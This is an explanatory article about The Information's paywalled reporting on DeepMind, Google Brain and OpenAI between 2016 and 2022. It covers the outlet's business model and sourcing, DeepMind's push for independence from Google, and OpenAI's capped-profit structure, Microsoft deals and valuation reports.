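# The Information's reporting on OpenAI and other AI labs before ChatGPT, 2016–2022

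## What The Information is and how its reports reach the public

The Information is an American subscription news website that covers the technology business. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in San Francisco in December 2013. In the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the site reported on money and conflict inside AI labs, usually citing unnamed sources. Most of those reports are behind a paywall, so the public knows them largely through other outlets' summaries.

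Three of the laboratories existed in 2016. DeepMind was a London company that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had founded in 2010 and Google had bought in 2014. In March 2016, its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Google Brain was a team inside Google that researched deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned two rival groups. OpenAI was a San Francisco nonprofit that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had announced in December 2015 with the aim of developing AI for everyone's benefit. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021.

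### A newsroom that lives on subscriptions

Lessin had spent eight years at the Journal and had come to find technology coverage repetitive and sensational, according to American Journalism Review's *‘The Information’ Website Launches; Access is Subscription-Only* (2013). She started with seven colleagues and charged $39 a month or $399 a year. The yearly price was still $399 almost a decade later, according to Axios' *The Information launches new subscription product for data and charts* (2023). She chose that price because it was roughly what a full Journal subscription cost, she said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside (The) Information* (2016).

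The site carried no advertising and had no outside investors. Lessin told the New York Times (Lee, 2020) that she had put in "less than $1 million" of her own money, and she kept full ownership. By August 2016 the company was taking in more cash than it spent (Fortune, 2016). That October she added two subscription tiers, one for students at $234 a year and one for professional investors at $10,000 (Nieman Lab, *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on how she’s scaling an already-expensive subscription product*, 2016). The investor tier included private monthly calls with the reporting team.

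Lessin has mostly declined to say how many people subscribe, so the count comes from scattered estimates. Observers guessed about 10,000 in late 2016. Three people familiar with the business told Lee that the number passed 20,000 around the middle of 2019, and Lessin would confirm only that it was higher than that by early 2020. By 2022 it was about 45,000. A figure of 360,000 "active readers" also circulated in 2022, but Axios explained that it included people who had only signed up for a free newsletter. The subscriber figures are therefore a better guide to how many people could read a whole article about OpenAI.

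The Information's few tens of thousands of subscribers were an unusual group that included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Its corporate clients included Goldman Sachs and Google, which it frequently covered. Lessin told Owens in *Inside The Information's paywall strategy* that half of subscribers or slightly fewer worked in technology. *Plotting The Information's expansion plans* (Roush, 2022) reported that about a third of the audience worked in financial services by September 2022. Such readers want to know what a company is worth, who is about to fund it and which executives are fighting, and the outlet's AI reports covered much the same topics.

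The staff was small for the range of its coverage, with ten full-time reporters in November 2016 and about two dozen reporters and editors in early 2020. Several came from the Journal, including Martin Peers, once Lessin's editor there, and Amir Efrati, the most important of them for the AI coverage. Efrati spent nine years at the Journal, where he was the first to report the arrest of the fraudster Bernie Madoff. He then helped launch The Information and later became its co-executive editor. His profile there lists prizes every year from 2017 to 2020 from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), all for work on Uber and on the limits and dangers of self-driving cars. The judges praised "the depth of his sources inside the companies" in SABEW's *Travel/Transportation; Small* (2019).

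Efrati's first SABEW prize for OpenAI coverage, in 2023, honoured reports on the OpenAI board's firing of Altman, a year after ChatGPT's release. Lessin's note to staff at The Information credited eight reporters, nearly as many as its whole reporting staff in 2016: Efrati, Erin Woo, Anissa Gardizy, Aaron Holmes, Jon Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Kate Clark and Cory Weinberg.

### From a phone call to someone else's headline

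The Information is known for reports that start with a reporter cultivating sources at the company or in the field they cover. Lessin wrote in a July 2016 column for the outlet that her reporters "make hundreds of phone calls a week" and have to find stories no one else is writing. In a job advertisement on its site, The Information asked applicants for deep sourcing and told them not to rely on announced news.

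Most people who talk to reporters about their employer are breaking its rules. In a policy that Poynter summarised, Henry Blodget, then running the news site Business Insider, said that almost nobody in business outside the press office has permission to speak to journalists, so a reporter who wants the story behind a press release has to promise not to expose the speaker. The reporter knows who such an unnamed source is, but the reader gets a description such as "a person with knowledge of the discussions". Many newsrooms have policies that allow unnamed sources only rarely but use them often, according to the Online News Association's *Confidential sources*.

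Some leads never become news stories. In December 2016, Lessin devoted a column to seven rumours that her staff had chased that year but not published as news. When reporters can confirm a story, the outlet publishes it as an exclusive, a report of facts that no other outlet has. Non-subscribers typically see the headline, byline, date and a few opening lines.

People without a subscription can read some of The Information's articles. Lessin explained in an interview excerpted by Talking Biz News that a subscriber can send a link that opens an article to anyone who gives an email address. By about early 2021, she was telling Owens that the site unlocked at least half of its stories for readers who gave an email address, which makes the paywall much less restrictive than its reputation suggests.

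Most people, however, learn of the story from free or larger outlets, whose reporters read the exclusive and write their own short version with the main fact and a credit to The Information. Each credited version advertises the original, and in the same interview with Talking Biz News, Lessin called this "a really important engine of growth". The company says the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, Bloomberg and other major outlets have followed its stories "thousands of times".

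Outlets that repeat a report from The Information usually keep the headline number or the name of the person leaving, but they often leave out how many sources there were, how close those sources were to the events and what the company replied. An outlet adds new evidence when it confirms the report with its own sources. When outlets only repeat the report with credit, the claim still depends on the people who spoke to the first reporter, no matter how many outlets carry it.

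### Exclusives and briefings

On 25 April 2017, Lessin launched Briefing, a feature covering stories that The Information had not broken. Poynter (2017) explained that it was meant to save subscribers from having to look elsewhere. From then on, the site did not fit the claim in its job advertisement for a Google reporter, reprinted by Talking Biz News, that "We only write stories with exclusive information." Each Briefing item linked to another publication's article and added a reporter's opinion of it, according to Nieman Lab's *The Information’s new Briefing is a continuous update of opinionated takes* (2017). One early item covered the payments company Square's deal for engineers from Yik Yak, a failing social app. Lessin objected to press descriptions of the deal as an acquisition and added: "I suspect that angle came from investor spin."

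Short items of this sort appeared in the same lists as the exclusives, under the same bylines. A page of Efrati's articles from July 2022 at The Information has five headlines. One, on layoffs at the software company Oracle, is labeled "Exclusive". The other four cover news that was available from public sources that week: Congress passing chip subsidies, Google delaying a change to its browser, Facebook's parent Meta reporting a fall in revenue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suing to stop Meta from buying a virtual-reality app. The FTC item also mentions a discovery The Information had reported seven months earlier, that the agency had opened an in-depth review of the purchase.

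Headlines about AI can mislead in the same way. Another page of Efrati's work at The Information includes the headline "Alphabet Merges Its Two AI Groups, DeepMind and Google Brain", without an exclusive label. Google announced that merger itself in April 2023. Anyone who counted all the archive's headlines naming AI labs would credit the outlet with uncovering news that the companies had announced publicly. It is safer to look for the label and then compare the article's date with that of the company's own announcement.

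### The argument over paywalled scoops

The case for the model is mostly financial. A site funded by advertising earns from every click and can do well by rewriting press releases quickly, but a site that charges $399 has to offer something readers cannot get free, most obviously facts that a company has not announced. There is decent evidence that this works. In 2016 Reed Albergotti wrote 4,000 words on Tony Fadell's management of Nest, a maker of smart-home devices that Google had bought and that was by then a business under Google's parent company. The reporting was slow and expensive, but it paid for itself. Albergotti told Lee that the story brought in more than 600 subscribers on its first day. Fadell later stepped down.

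AI labs were well suited to this kind of reporting because they chose most of what the public learned about them. The exceptions were a few compulsory filings, such as DeepMind's annual accounts in Britain and OpenAI's tax returns as a nonprofit. Disputes over control or a funding round still under negotiation would not appear in those filings or in the labs' own announcements.

But The Information charges for its reports. In an interview with Lessin, *The Information's Jessica Lessin built a newsroom she wanted to work in*, Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab (2021) raised the objection that if good journalism costs money, most people will read whatever is free, including what is wrong. Lessin replied that big stories get out anyway because dozens of outlets pick them up: "If the story is important enough, everyone will know about it." This is a fair answer for the central fact of a big story, but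 a weaker one for the details, and it leaves editors at other outlets to decide what is important. In 2018, those editors might well have considered a quarrel between two research groups at Google minor.

Sources may also have motives to mislead. Even Blodget, arguing for unnamed sources in the policy that Poynter quoted, conceded that some of them "spin and lie and exaggerate". An investor who leaks a company's valuation may want to push it up, and an employee who describes a feud has usually taken a side in it. Lessin's remark about Yik Yak shows that she looks for such motives in other people's reporting. She defends her own reporting by pointing to its readers. She told Columbia Journalism Review that subscribers know the industry and keep paying because they recognise the stories as true and tough. That probably discourages errors, since a Google executive will notice a false report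 about Google. But the executive has no duty to tell anyone else, and outsiders still cannot examine the evidence.

Named sources would solve the problem, and the outlet sometimes gets them. In June 2017 it reported that six women accused the venture capitalist Justin Caldbeck of unwanted sexual advances, and three of them spoke on the record. Caldbeck resigned. When nobody will go on the record, outsiders can only wait for documents to check a report against. The FTC's lawsuit against Meta provided such a check on the earlier report of a review, seven months after that report.

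Critics have also complained for years that Lessin is too close to the people she covers. Zuckerberg was a groomsman at her wedding and a guest at the site's launch party. Her advisers included John Doerr, an early investor in Google. The Information sells event sponsorships to businesses it reports on, though it states on its site that these "never affect coverage". Lessin told Lee that she draws careful lines around her personal life. The record is mixed. Before the Caldbeck story ran, men she respected suggested to her that the claims were overblown, but she published it. Lee judged in 2020 that the site had published tough stories about Facebook but had "only taken smaller swipes" so far.

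### AI labs among the outlet's subjects

One of The Information's first articles, in December 2013, was about deep learning at Apple. On 28 October 2015, six weeks before OpenAI's founders announced it, the outlet was advertising for a full-time AI reporter, according to *The Information seeks artificial intelligence reporter* (Roush, 2015). The advertisement called the moment "ground zero of a revolution", but also warned that "we're not that close to replicating the way our brains work". The outlet wanted the reporter to cover how Google, Facebook, Apple and other businesses were using the technology. The advertisement mentioned robots and self-driving cars but not DeepMind.

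That emphasis lasted. In October 2016 Altman spoke at the outlet's conference for subscribers, and The Information billed him as president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups. He was also co-chairman of OpenAI by then, but the write-up of the session was about investors putting too much money into weak companies. In a letter for the site's fifth birthday in December 2018, Lessin listed the work The Information was proudest of, and no AI lab was on the list. The trends she said the site had spotted early included scooters, blockchain and the problems of virtual reality.

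In October 2021 The Information was hiring reporters to cover Microsoft and cloud computing, autonomous vehicles and gig work, and corporate culture, but had no opening for AI. These vacancies are weak evidence of how it covered AI, because they exclude filled posts, but they suggest that AI stories could fit within other beats. The Google beat included DeepMind and Google Brain, and produced reports of conflict between them in 2018. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft made it a natural subject for whoever covered Microsoft, as in the October 2022 exclusive on the two companies' funding talks. The outlet advertised for a reporter dedicated to OpenAI much later, in May 2025, according to Roush (2025) in *The Information seeks an Open AI reporter*.

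## DeepMind and Google Brain: reports of conflict inside Google

In January 2014, about two months after its launch, The Information reported that Google was buying DeepMind for more than $500 million, citing two people familiar with the deal. It also reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how the company used DeepMind's technology.

DeepMind's founders appear to have wanted that board to have real power. According to an article excerpted on the blog Afflictor, The Information reported that the board would have authority over how Google could use AI research, and that DeepMind had insisted on it before agreeing to sell. The Information treated this as a term of the sale, alongside the price. The lab had no commercial products when its founders negotiated this, though it had published a paper on a neural network that learned to play the Atari game Breakout.

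The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) reports that Google promised a board, but that outsiders never learned who sat on it or how far its powers went. The most interesting part of the 2014 report, the board's authority over Google, therefore still rests on unnamed sources.

### Google splits its AI chief's job

On Monday 2 April 2018, The Information reported that John Giannandrea was stepping down as Google's head of search and AI. Engadget (2018) relayed that Google would split the job between Ben Gomes, a long-serving search engineer, who would run search, and Jeff Dean, who would run AI while continuing to lead Google Brain. Google confirmed the change the same day. It had combined the two divisions under Giannandrea only in February 2016, according to BusinessTech's *Google announces management shake up* (2018).

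The report was right about the split but apparently wrong about Giannandrea's plans. Engadget wrote that he was staying at Google and reportedly wanted to be "more hands on with technology". Late on Tuesday, the New York Times reported that he was going to run AI strategy at Apple (Meyer, 2018, *Apple Just Poached Google's AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter*). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had told staff about the hire in an email that morning, and Giannandrea would report directly to Cook, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *John Giannandrea Leaves Google To Join Apple* (2018). Search Engine Land, which credited The Information for the news about Gomes, had also written that Giannandrea would remain at Google, and had to correct its article.

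The mistake probably started with The Information's sources, since Engadget presented the claim as part of The Information's report. People who knew about a reorganisation at Google may not have known about a job offer from Apple, and anyone who did had good reason to keep quiet.

Dean's promotion put the head of Google Brain in charge of AI across Google, but the rival lab DeepMind remained outside his control because it was a separate division of Alphabet. 9to5Google still described DeepMind that way after the reshuffle. Engadget's description of all Google's AI work as "under one banner" therefore applied only to Google itself.

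### Complaints about DeepMind's "special status"

Another report by The Information that spring, summarized by the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup, described some Google researchers' discontent with that arrangement. Some developers in Google's other AI groups, including Google Brain, were unhappy that DeepMind brought in so little revenue. Others resented its "special status" within Alphabet, which let it spend years on projects before they produced anything.

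The report's main example was a video recommendation system that DeepMind was supposed to develop for YouTube but did not complete. A better system can be worth a great deal of money to a site that sells advertising. The report partly blamed the time difference between London and California for the failure. It also described a feud between DeepMind and YouTube over sharing data, which sounds like the bigger obstacle, because such a system learns from records of what people have watched.

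DeepMind also objected to a "powered by DeepMind" label on some of the Google products it had helped create. This is odd, because colleagues were accusing the lab of contributing too little. MobileSyrup attributed the objection to DeepMind being a very private company. DeepMind's leaders may also not have wanted the public to see the lab as a supplier to Google, though that is a guess.

DeepMind was expensive. It lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to company filings cited by The Verge. The losses were public, but The Information reported that people elsewhere in Google minded them, and gave some specific reasons.

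Besides the YouTube project, DeepMind's research went into improving battery life on Android phones and cutting energy costs in Google's data centres, though The Verge judged the financial benefit of both unclear. The researchers who complained about DeepMind were also competing with it for standing within Google.

Later reporting suggests that the disagreement was real and lasted. In 2026, Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* repeated the finding of a 2025 Reuters investigation that Hassabis had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. Hassabis's allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business or cared too much about long-term science. Google Brain's researchers could have had much the same argument with DeepMind in 2018.

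### DeepMind asks for more independence

DeepMind's leaders wanted more of the independence that some of their colleagues resented. In May 2021, Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported that the lab's senior managers had spent years negotiating with Google for "an independent legal structure for the sensitive research they do", as quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google DeepMind* (2021). Google had called off the talks, and DeepMind had told its staff so in late April.

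According to The Verge's summary of Olson's report, the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab. Under that structure, Google would have kept paying for the research while giving up much of an owner's control over the results.

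A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and that it still had operational autonomy. The statement did not say that Google had turned DeepMind down, but it confirmed on the record that discussions had taken place. Until then, the evidence for them had come from Olson's unnamed sources.

Olson also reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. This reversed the arrangement The Information had described seven years earlier, in 2014. According to that report, DeepMind had sold itself on the condition that a board could restrict what Google did with AI. The Verge noted that the Journal's article did not explain what had happened to the original board.

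Another rival, The Economist's magazine 1843, covered the question of control in 2019, two years before Olson. Its long article, *DeepMind and Google*, was subtitled "the battle to control artificial intelligence". The Verge recalled the article's claim that the ethics board owned any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, that DeepMind created. This goes well beyond The Information's account, in which the board had a say over how Google used the research. Building AGI was DeepMind's stated goal, so the board would have owned the most valuable thing the lab could produce.

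The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis that covers DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That is far better access than a reporter usually gets through unnamed sources, but it also means the book relies on the memory of someone who took part in the dispute and lost.

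### Did The Information miss the talks?

The Information may have reported the quarrel over money and products but missed the negotiation over who would control AGI. MobileSyrup's summary of the 2018 report doesn't mention the negotiation, and the Journal presented its own 2021 story as new.

However, the Journal said only that nobody had previously reported the end of the talks, which DeepMind's staff had heard about just a month or so earlier. This left open whether anyone had already reported the talks themselves.

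The Information published 32 exclusives from 15 March to 11 May 2017, and none of their headlines or opening lines mentions DeepMind. Six were about Uber, whose chief executive was then in serious trouble. Six were about Alphabet, including ones on a Google Home speaker with built-in Wi-Fi and a form in which employees gave up their right to sue over pornography at work. Another covered the AI plans of Tencent, the Chinese internet company.

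The Information published another 40 exclusives from 5 to 27 June and from 9 July to 1 August 2018, and again none was about DeepMind. In June, it reported on Walmart's deal to use image-recognition software from the startup Clarifai. In July, it described Huawei's effort to put AI into everything it made, from phones to surveillance cameras. It also published a major story that summer about Google's plan for a news app that would comply with Chinese censorship.

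Together these lists cover about fifteen weeks out of seven years. They show that the AI stories on the outlet's front page were mostly about large companies buying AI or building it into products. They can't rule out that The Information wrote about DeepMind's talks with Google at some other time. Even if it published nothing about the talks, its reporters may have known about them, since they sometimes pursued stories that they could not confirm well enough to publish.

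A more limited criticism holds up, which is that before ChatGPT the prominent accounts of who would control DeepMind's most advanced work came from 1843 and the Wall Street Journal, although The Information had covered the subject early, in 2014. Its 2018 report relied at least partly on the grievances of people in Google's other research groups, who would have known about an unfinished YouTube project but were much less likely to know what DeepMind's founders were asking for in private talks about the lab's legal structure.

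Rivals also beat The Information to other DeepMind news. Mallaby credits Bloomberg with reporting in August 2019 that the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was on leave. Suleyman had built DeepMind's health division into a team of 100 people, according to Fortune (2019). In July 2017, Britain's data privacy regulator found that the Royal Free Hospital in London had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records for an app called Streams, and Suleyman apologised. In late 2018, while DeepMind was still asking for more autonomy, Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team, one of DeepMind's few product groups.

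### The merger of the two labs

ChatGPT's success made it much harder for Alphabet to justify keeping two rival labs. In April 2023 it combined DeepMind and Google Brain into a single unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge and Dean as chief scientist. Google Brain's researchers, who had resented DeepMind's privileges, now worked for its founder. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind published, Hassabis wrote that AGI could bring "one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history".

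Jon Victor and Amir Efrati covered the two groups' cooperation that year for The Information, under a headline that described them as agreeing to "Pause Grudges" to chase OpenAI. The conflict may not have ended there. In 2024 Victor wrote an exclusive about Hassabis, whom The Information described in the subtitle as having everything an AI leader could need "except the one thing he wants most: control".

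Victor's article opens with a meeting in March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot was ridiculed for racist responses. Hassabis told staff that their unit built the underlying technology but that other people at Google were responsible for getting it to users, according to one person who heard the remarks. This dispute was about products, which is very different from the founders' argument that no single company should control powerful AI.

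Hassabis had considered leaving Google before the merger, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. He was unhappy with the company's focus on making money from AI and had reorganised parts of the lab to give pure research more weight. He also complained about employees leaving for OpenAI and about the press coverage of their departures. Tensions between the former labs persisted, and Woo's later exclusive, *Google’s AI Efforts Marred by Turf Disputes*, again reported on internal rivalry.

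In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left Google to start a company that Google will invest in, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some DeepMind employees saw the changes as a further loss of independence. Employees also told Fortune (2026) that power was moving back to Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

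## OpenAI's turn to business: the 2019 company, Microsoft's money and GPT-3 sales

While DeepMind's founders tried to reduce Google's control over them, OpenAI's leaders were looking for someone rich enough to pay for their research. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit funded by donations, and by 2017 its researchers thought progress depended heavily on how much computing power they could buy. That July, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the lab had to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He wrote that he had reason to believe AGI would take "less than $10B in hardware".

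That email is public because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the court documents and from OpenAI's blog posts responding to him. Each side released what suited it, so the collection surely has gaps. But the messages were written years before the lawsuit, so they are a useful check on what journalists reported at the time.

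### A limit on profits

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money and was controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced the company in a blog post, and Bloomberg and TechCrunch covered the news, so it was not an exclusive for The Information.

OpenAI called the arrangement "capped profit". Investors' returns were limited to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

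A cap of 100 times the investment is generous. Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (2020), quoted an online commenter who noted that early investors in Google had made roughly 20 times their money. The nonprofit would therefore receive nothing from the cap unless OpenAI's investors made several times what Google's had. OpenAI answered that AGI would be worth far more than that.

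The board was the other safeguard. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. TechCrunch used the word "theoretically" when it explained who had control.

The idea was about a year old by then. In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders had been considering an initial coin offering, a sale of cryptocurrency tokens to the public, but members of the safety team had concerns and Musk refused to support it. On 25 March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that Altman was now working on an investment for four or five large companies "with a return capped at 50x". *OpenAI Email Archives* doesn't explain why the cap for the first investors ended up twice as high. OpenAI said publicly that 100 times was "commensurate with the risks". The Information's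 reporters looked for private negotiations like this one, which went on for a year before OpenAI announced the result.

Altman sent Musk a draft of the blog post five days before OpenAI published it. In the draft, OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" while it worked on AGI. The published post omits that phrase but keeps the preceding sentence, in which OpenAI promised to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". Altman also told Musk that OpenAI was already discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment". The published post gave readers little idea of how close the commercial deals were.

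The first round was led by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who stepped in after Musk balked, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation.

### Microsoft's $1 billion

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced that it was investing $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies would build supercomputers together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for selling its technology. In a separate notice, OpenAI (2019) called Microsoft "our exclusive cloud provider". Bloomberg reported the deal the same day in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019). As with OpenAI LP, the news came from the companies' own announcements.

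Within two days, Fortune got more of the terms on the record. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, said by email that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the company and had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's profit cap (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Brockman saw no conflict with the founding ideals, because OpenAI could refuse to license any technology if licensing it went against its mission.

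Much of the money would return to Microsoft. *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI* quotes a New York Times interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that OpenAI would spend the money on Microsoft's computers and that the payments might stretch over a decade or more.

It is less clear whether Microsoft paid in cash. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports that Altman told a conference in October 2019 that the $1 billion was "cash" and not cloud credits. Four months later, Hao reported that Microsoft had split it between cash and Azure credits. In October 2022, The Information also reported, citing one person, that Microsoft's earlier backing included credits. Because two outlets reported this more than two years apart, Altman's account is hard to accept as complete. The difference matters because OpenAI can't pay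 salaries with credits, and because Microsoft can supply computing time for less than it charges.

The Information's best reporting on the Microsoft deal was a 12 October 2020 exclusive by Kevin McLaughlin and Amir Efrati about cloud companies that boast of "exclusive" customers. Its opening example was OpenAI, which was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with Microsoft's competitor Google Cloud and had been among Google Cloud's ten largest commercial customers since at least 2018, according to two people with direct knowledge. A year earlier, Brockman had said at the conference where Altman also spoke that OpenAI would run its AI projects "exclusively" on Azure.

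The report's sources knew how Google Cloud's customers ranked, so they probably worked there or once had, and they had an obvious interest in undercutting a rival's marketing. The report still looks sound, because Altman wrote to Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal "to move our computing from Google to Microsoft", so OpenAI was certainly a substantial Google customer that year. The email doesn't show how much OpenAI still spent at Google after July 2019. Moving large research projects between clouds takes time, and some of the spending may have come from older contracts.

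McLaughlin and Efrati also traced OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft to 2016, when OpenAI began buying Azure services. According to the emails, Microsoft first offered $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million, and wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" its products in return. Musk replied that the proposal made him "feel nauseous". Microsoft dropped the demand, and Musk agreed on condition that it not use the deal in its advertising.

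### Selling GPT-3

OpenAI kept its promise to avoid commercial products for fifteen months. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a paid service that lets other companies' software send text to a model and get its output back. Customers would use it to access GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives. A developer could describe a task in ordinary English, add a few examples and get a summary, a translation or marketing copy. Vanian (2020), *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, covered the launch for Fortune the same day.

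The first public account of the prices came from Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who posted them on Reddit. TNW, a technology news site, then reported them. OpenAI charged by the token, a piece of a word, and 2 million tokens came to about 3,000 pages by Branwen's estimate. From 1 October 2020 there would be a free trial, custom deals for large customers and two standard plans:

| Monthly price | Tokens included | Price per thousand included | Price per extra thousand |
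|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 million | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| $400 | 10 million | 4 cents | 6 cents |

A customer who used 10 million tokens on the smaller plan would pay $740, almost twice the price of the larger plan, so growing businesses had a reason to upgrade. These were still small sums for a lab that wanted billions. To bring in $1 million a month, OpenAI needed 10,000 customers on the smaller plan or 2,500 on the larger. It had received tens of thousands of applications by September, according to VentureBeat, but many applicants were presumably curious hobbyists. TNW thought most hobbyists would be unable to afford GPT-3 at these prices.

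On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3. Other companies could still pay for GPT-3's output through the API, which ran on Azure, but Microsoft got the right to build the model into its own products. VentureBeat wrote that the implications "weren't immediately clear", and the financial terms were not public. The Information's report on OpenAI's spending at Google came out three weeks later. Microsoft held exclusive commercial rights of some kind until 2026, when it lost them and Amazon's cloud business prepared to sell OpenAI's models as well, according to TechRepublic's *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License*.

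Sales of the API grew slowly. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI had taken in $28 million in 2022 and lost about $540 million, which means it spent roughly $20 for every dollar it earned. Fortune had published almost the same numbers in January 2023 as OpenAI's forecasts for 2022, so The Information was probably not the first to report the size of the loss.

Before ChatGPT, investors were paying for what OpenAI might become, because its sales came nowhere near justifying the price. Sales grew very quickly after ChatGPT's release. By October 2023, Altman was telling staff that revenue was running at $1.3 billion a year, according to an article by The Information listed in *Complex forecast topic*, a timeline of the company's finances.

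### The exclusive of October 2022

That price was the main finding of *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft*, The Information's most important report on OpenAI before ChatGPT. Holmes, Clark and two colleagues published it on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before the chatbot's release.

The article cited a single person with knowledge of the discussions for its claims that OpenAI was in advanced talks with Microsoft about more funding and that Microsoft's earlier investment had included cloud credits. It cited "several people with knowledge of the deal" for its claim that existing shareholders had sold OpenAI stock in 2021 at a price that valued the company at nearly $20 billion. The buyers included the investment firms Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global Management, Bedrock Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

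A sale like this, known as a secondary sale, brings the company no money. If a buyer pays $20 million for a thousandth of the company, the whole company is worth $20 billion on paper, but the $20 million goes to the seller. The 2021 sale therefore gave OpenAI no money for its computing bills, which helps explain why it was back in talks with Microsoft a year later.

The Wall Street Journal reported the Microsoft talks on the same day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) cited both outlets for the talks but only The Information for the valuation. The Journal's story makes the claim about the talks much more reliable than a single unnamed source would, provided the two newsrooms didn't rely on the same person. SiliconANGLE did not say how many sources each claim had, and it did not mention the credits.

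In January 2023 the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft was considering an investment of $10 billion. Reed Albergotti, who had written The Information's Nest story, was one of the two reporters on the piece. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, reported the plan from Fortune's own sources. The Information had reported the talks early, but other outlets were first to report the amount. It ran only a short item with "Reportedly" in the headline and said it was unclear whether the sum included the credits OpenAI needed. On 23 January Microsoft announced a "multibillion dollar" investment without giving the amount, and mentioned that it had also invested in 2021. The Information later put Microsoft's total commitment at more than $13 billion.

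The valuation is harder to confirm. In January 2023 the Journal reported that investors were discussing buying OpenAI shares at a valuation of about $29 billion, and that a similar sale in 2021 had valued the company at about $14 billion. That 2021 figure is about $6 billion lower than The Information's. Depending on which is right, OpenAI's value either doubled between 2021 and early 2023 or rose by less than half.

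Both could be right if there was more than one sale in 2021. The unusual securities may also have caused some of the confusion. Victor and Woo explained in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that OpenAI's employees sold "profit units", or rights to future profits, in early 2023. Valuing the whole company from the price of a capped right to profits requires assumptions, and two sources may make different ones. Victor and Woo put the company's value in the 2023 sale at roughly $27 billion, which also differs from the Journal's figure, though by much less.

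Musk's exchange with Altman is weak evidence for the $20 billion figure. On 23 October 2022, three days after the exclusive, Musk texted Altman that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" and called it "a bait and switch". Altman defended the capped profit in his reply and did not dispute the number. But Musk had probably just read the news, and Altman had more urgent things to answer than the exact figure. No public filing settles the matter, so the safest statement is that buyers in 2021 valued OpenAI at between $14 billion and $20 billion.

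### Following the money and following the mission

Hao's profile came out in February 2020, before The Information published its report on OpenAI's bills at Google. She spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 with the company's permission and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. She concluded that competition and the need for money were making OpenAI less open than it had promised to be. Leaders were keeping a large research project secret while talking about transparency. Employees' pay depended partly on how well they had absorbed the company's charter, the 2018 document setting out its mission.

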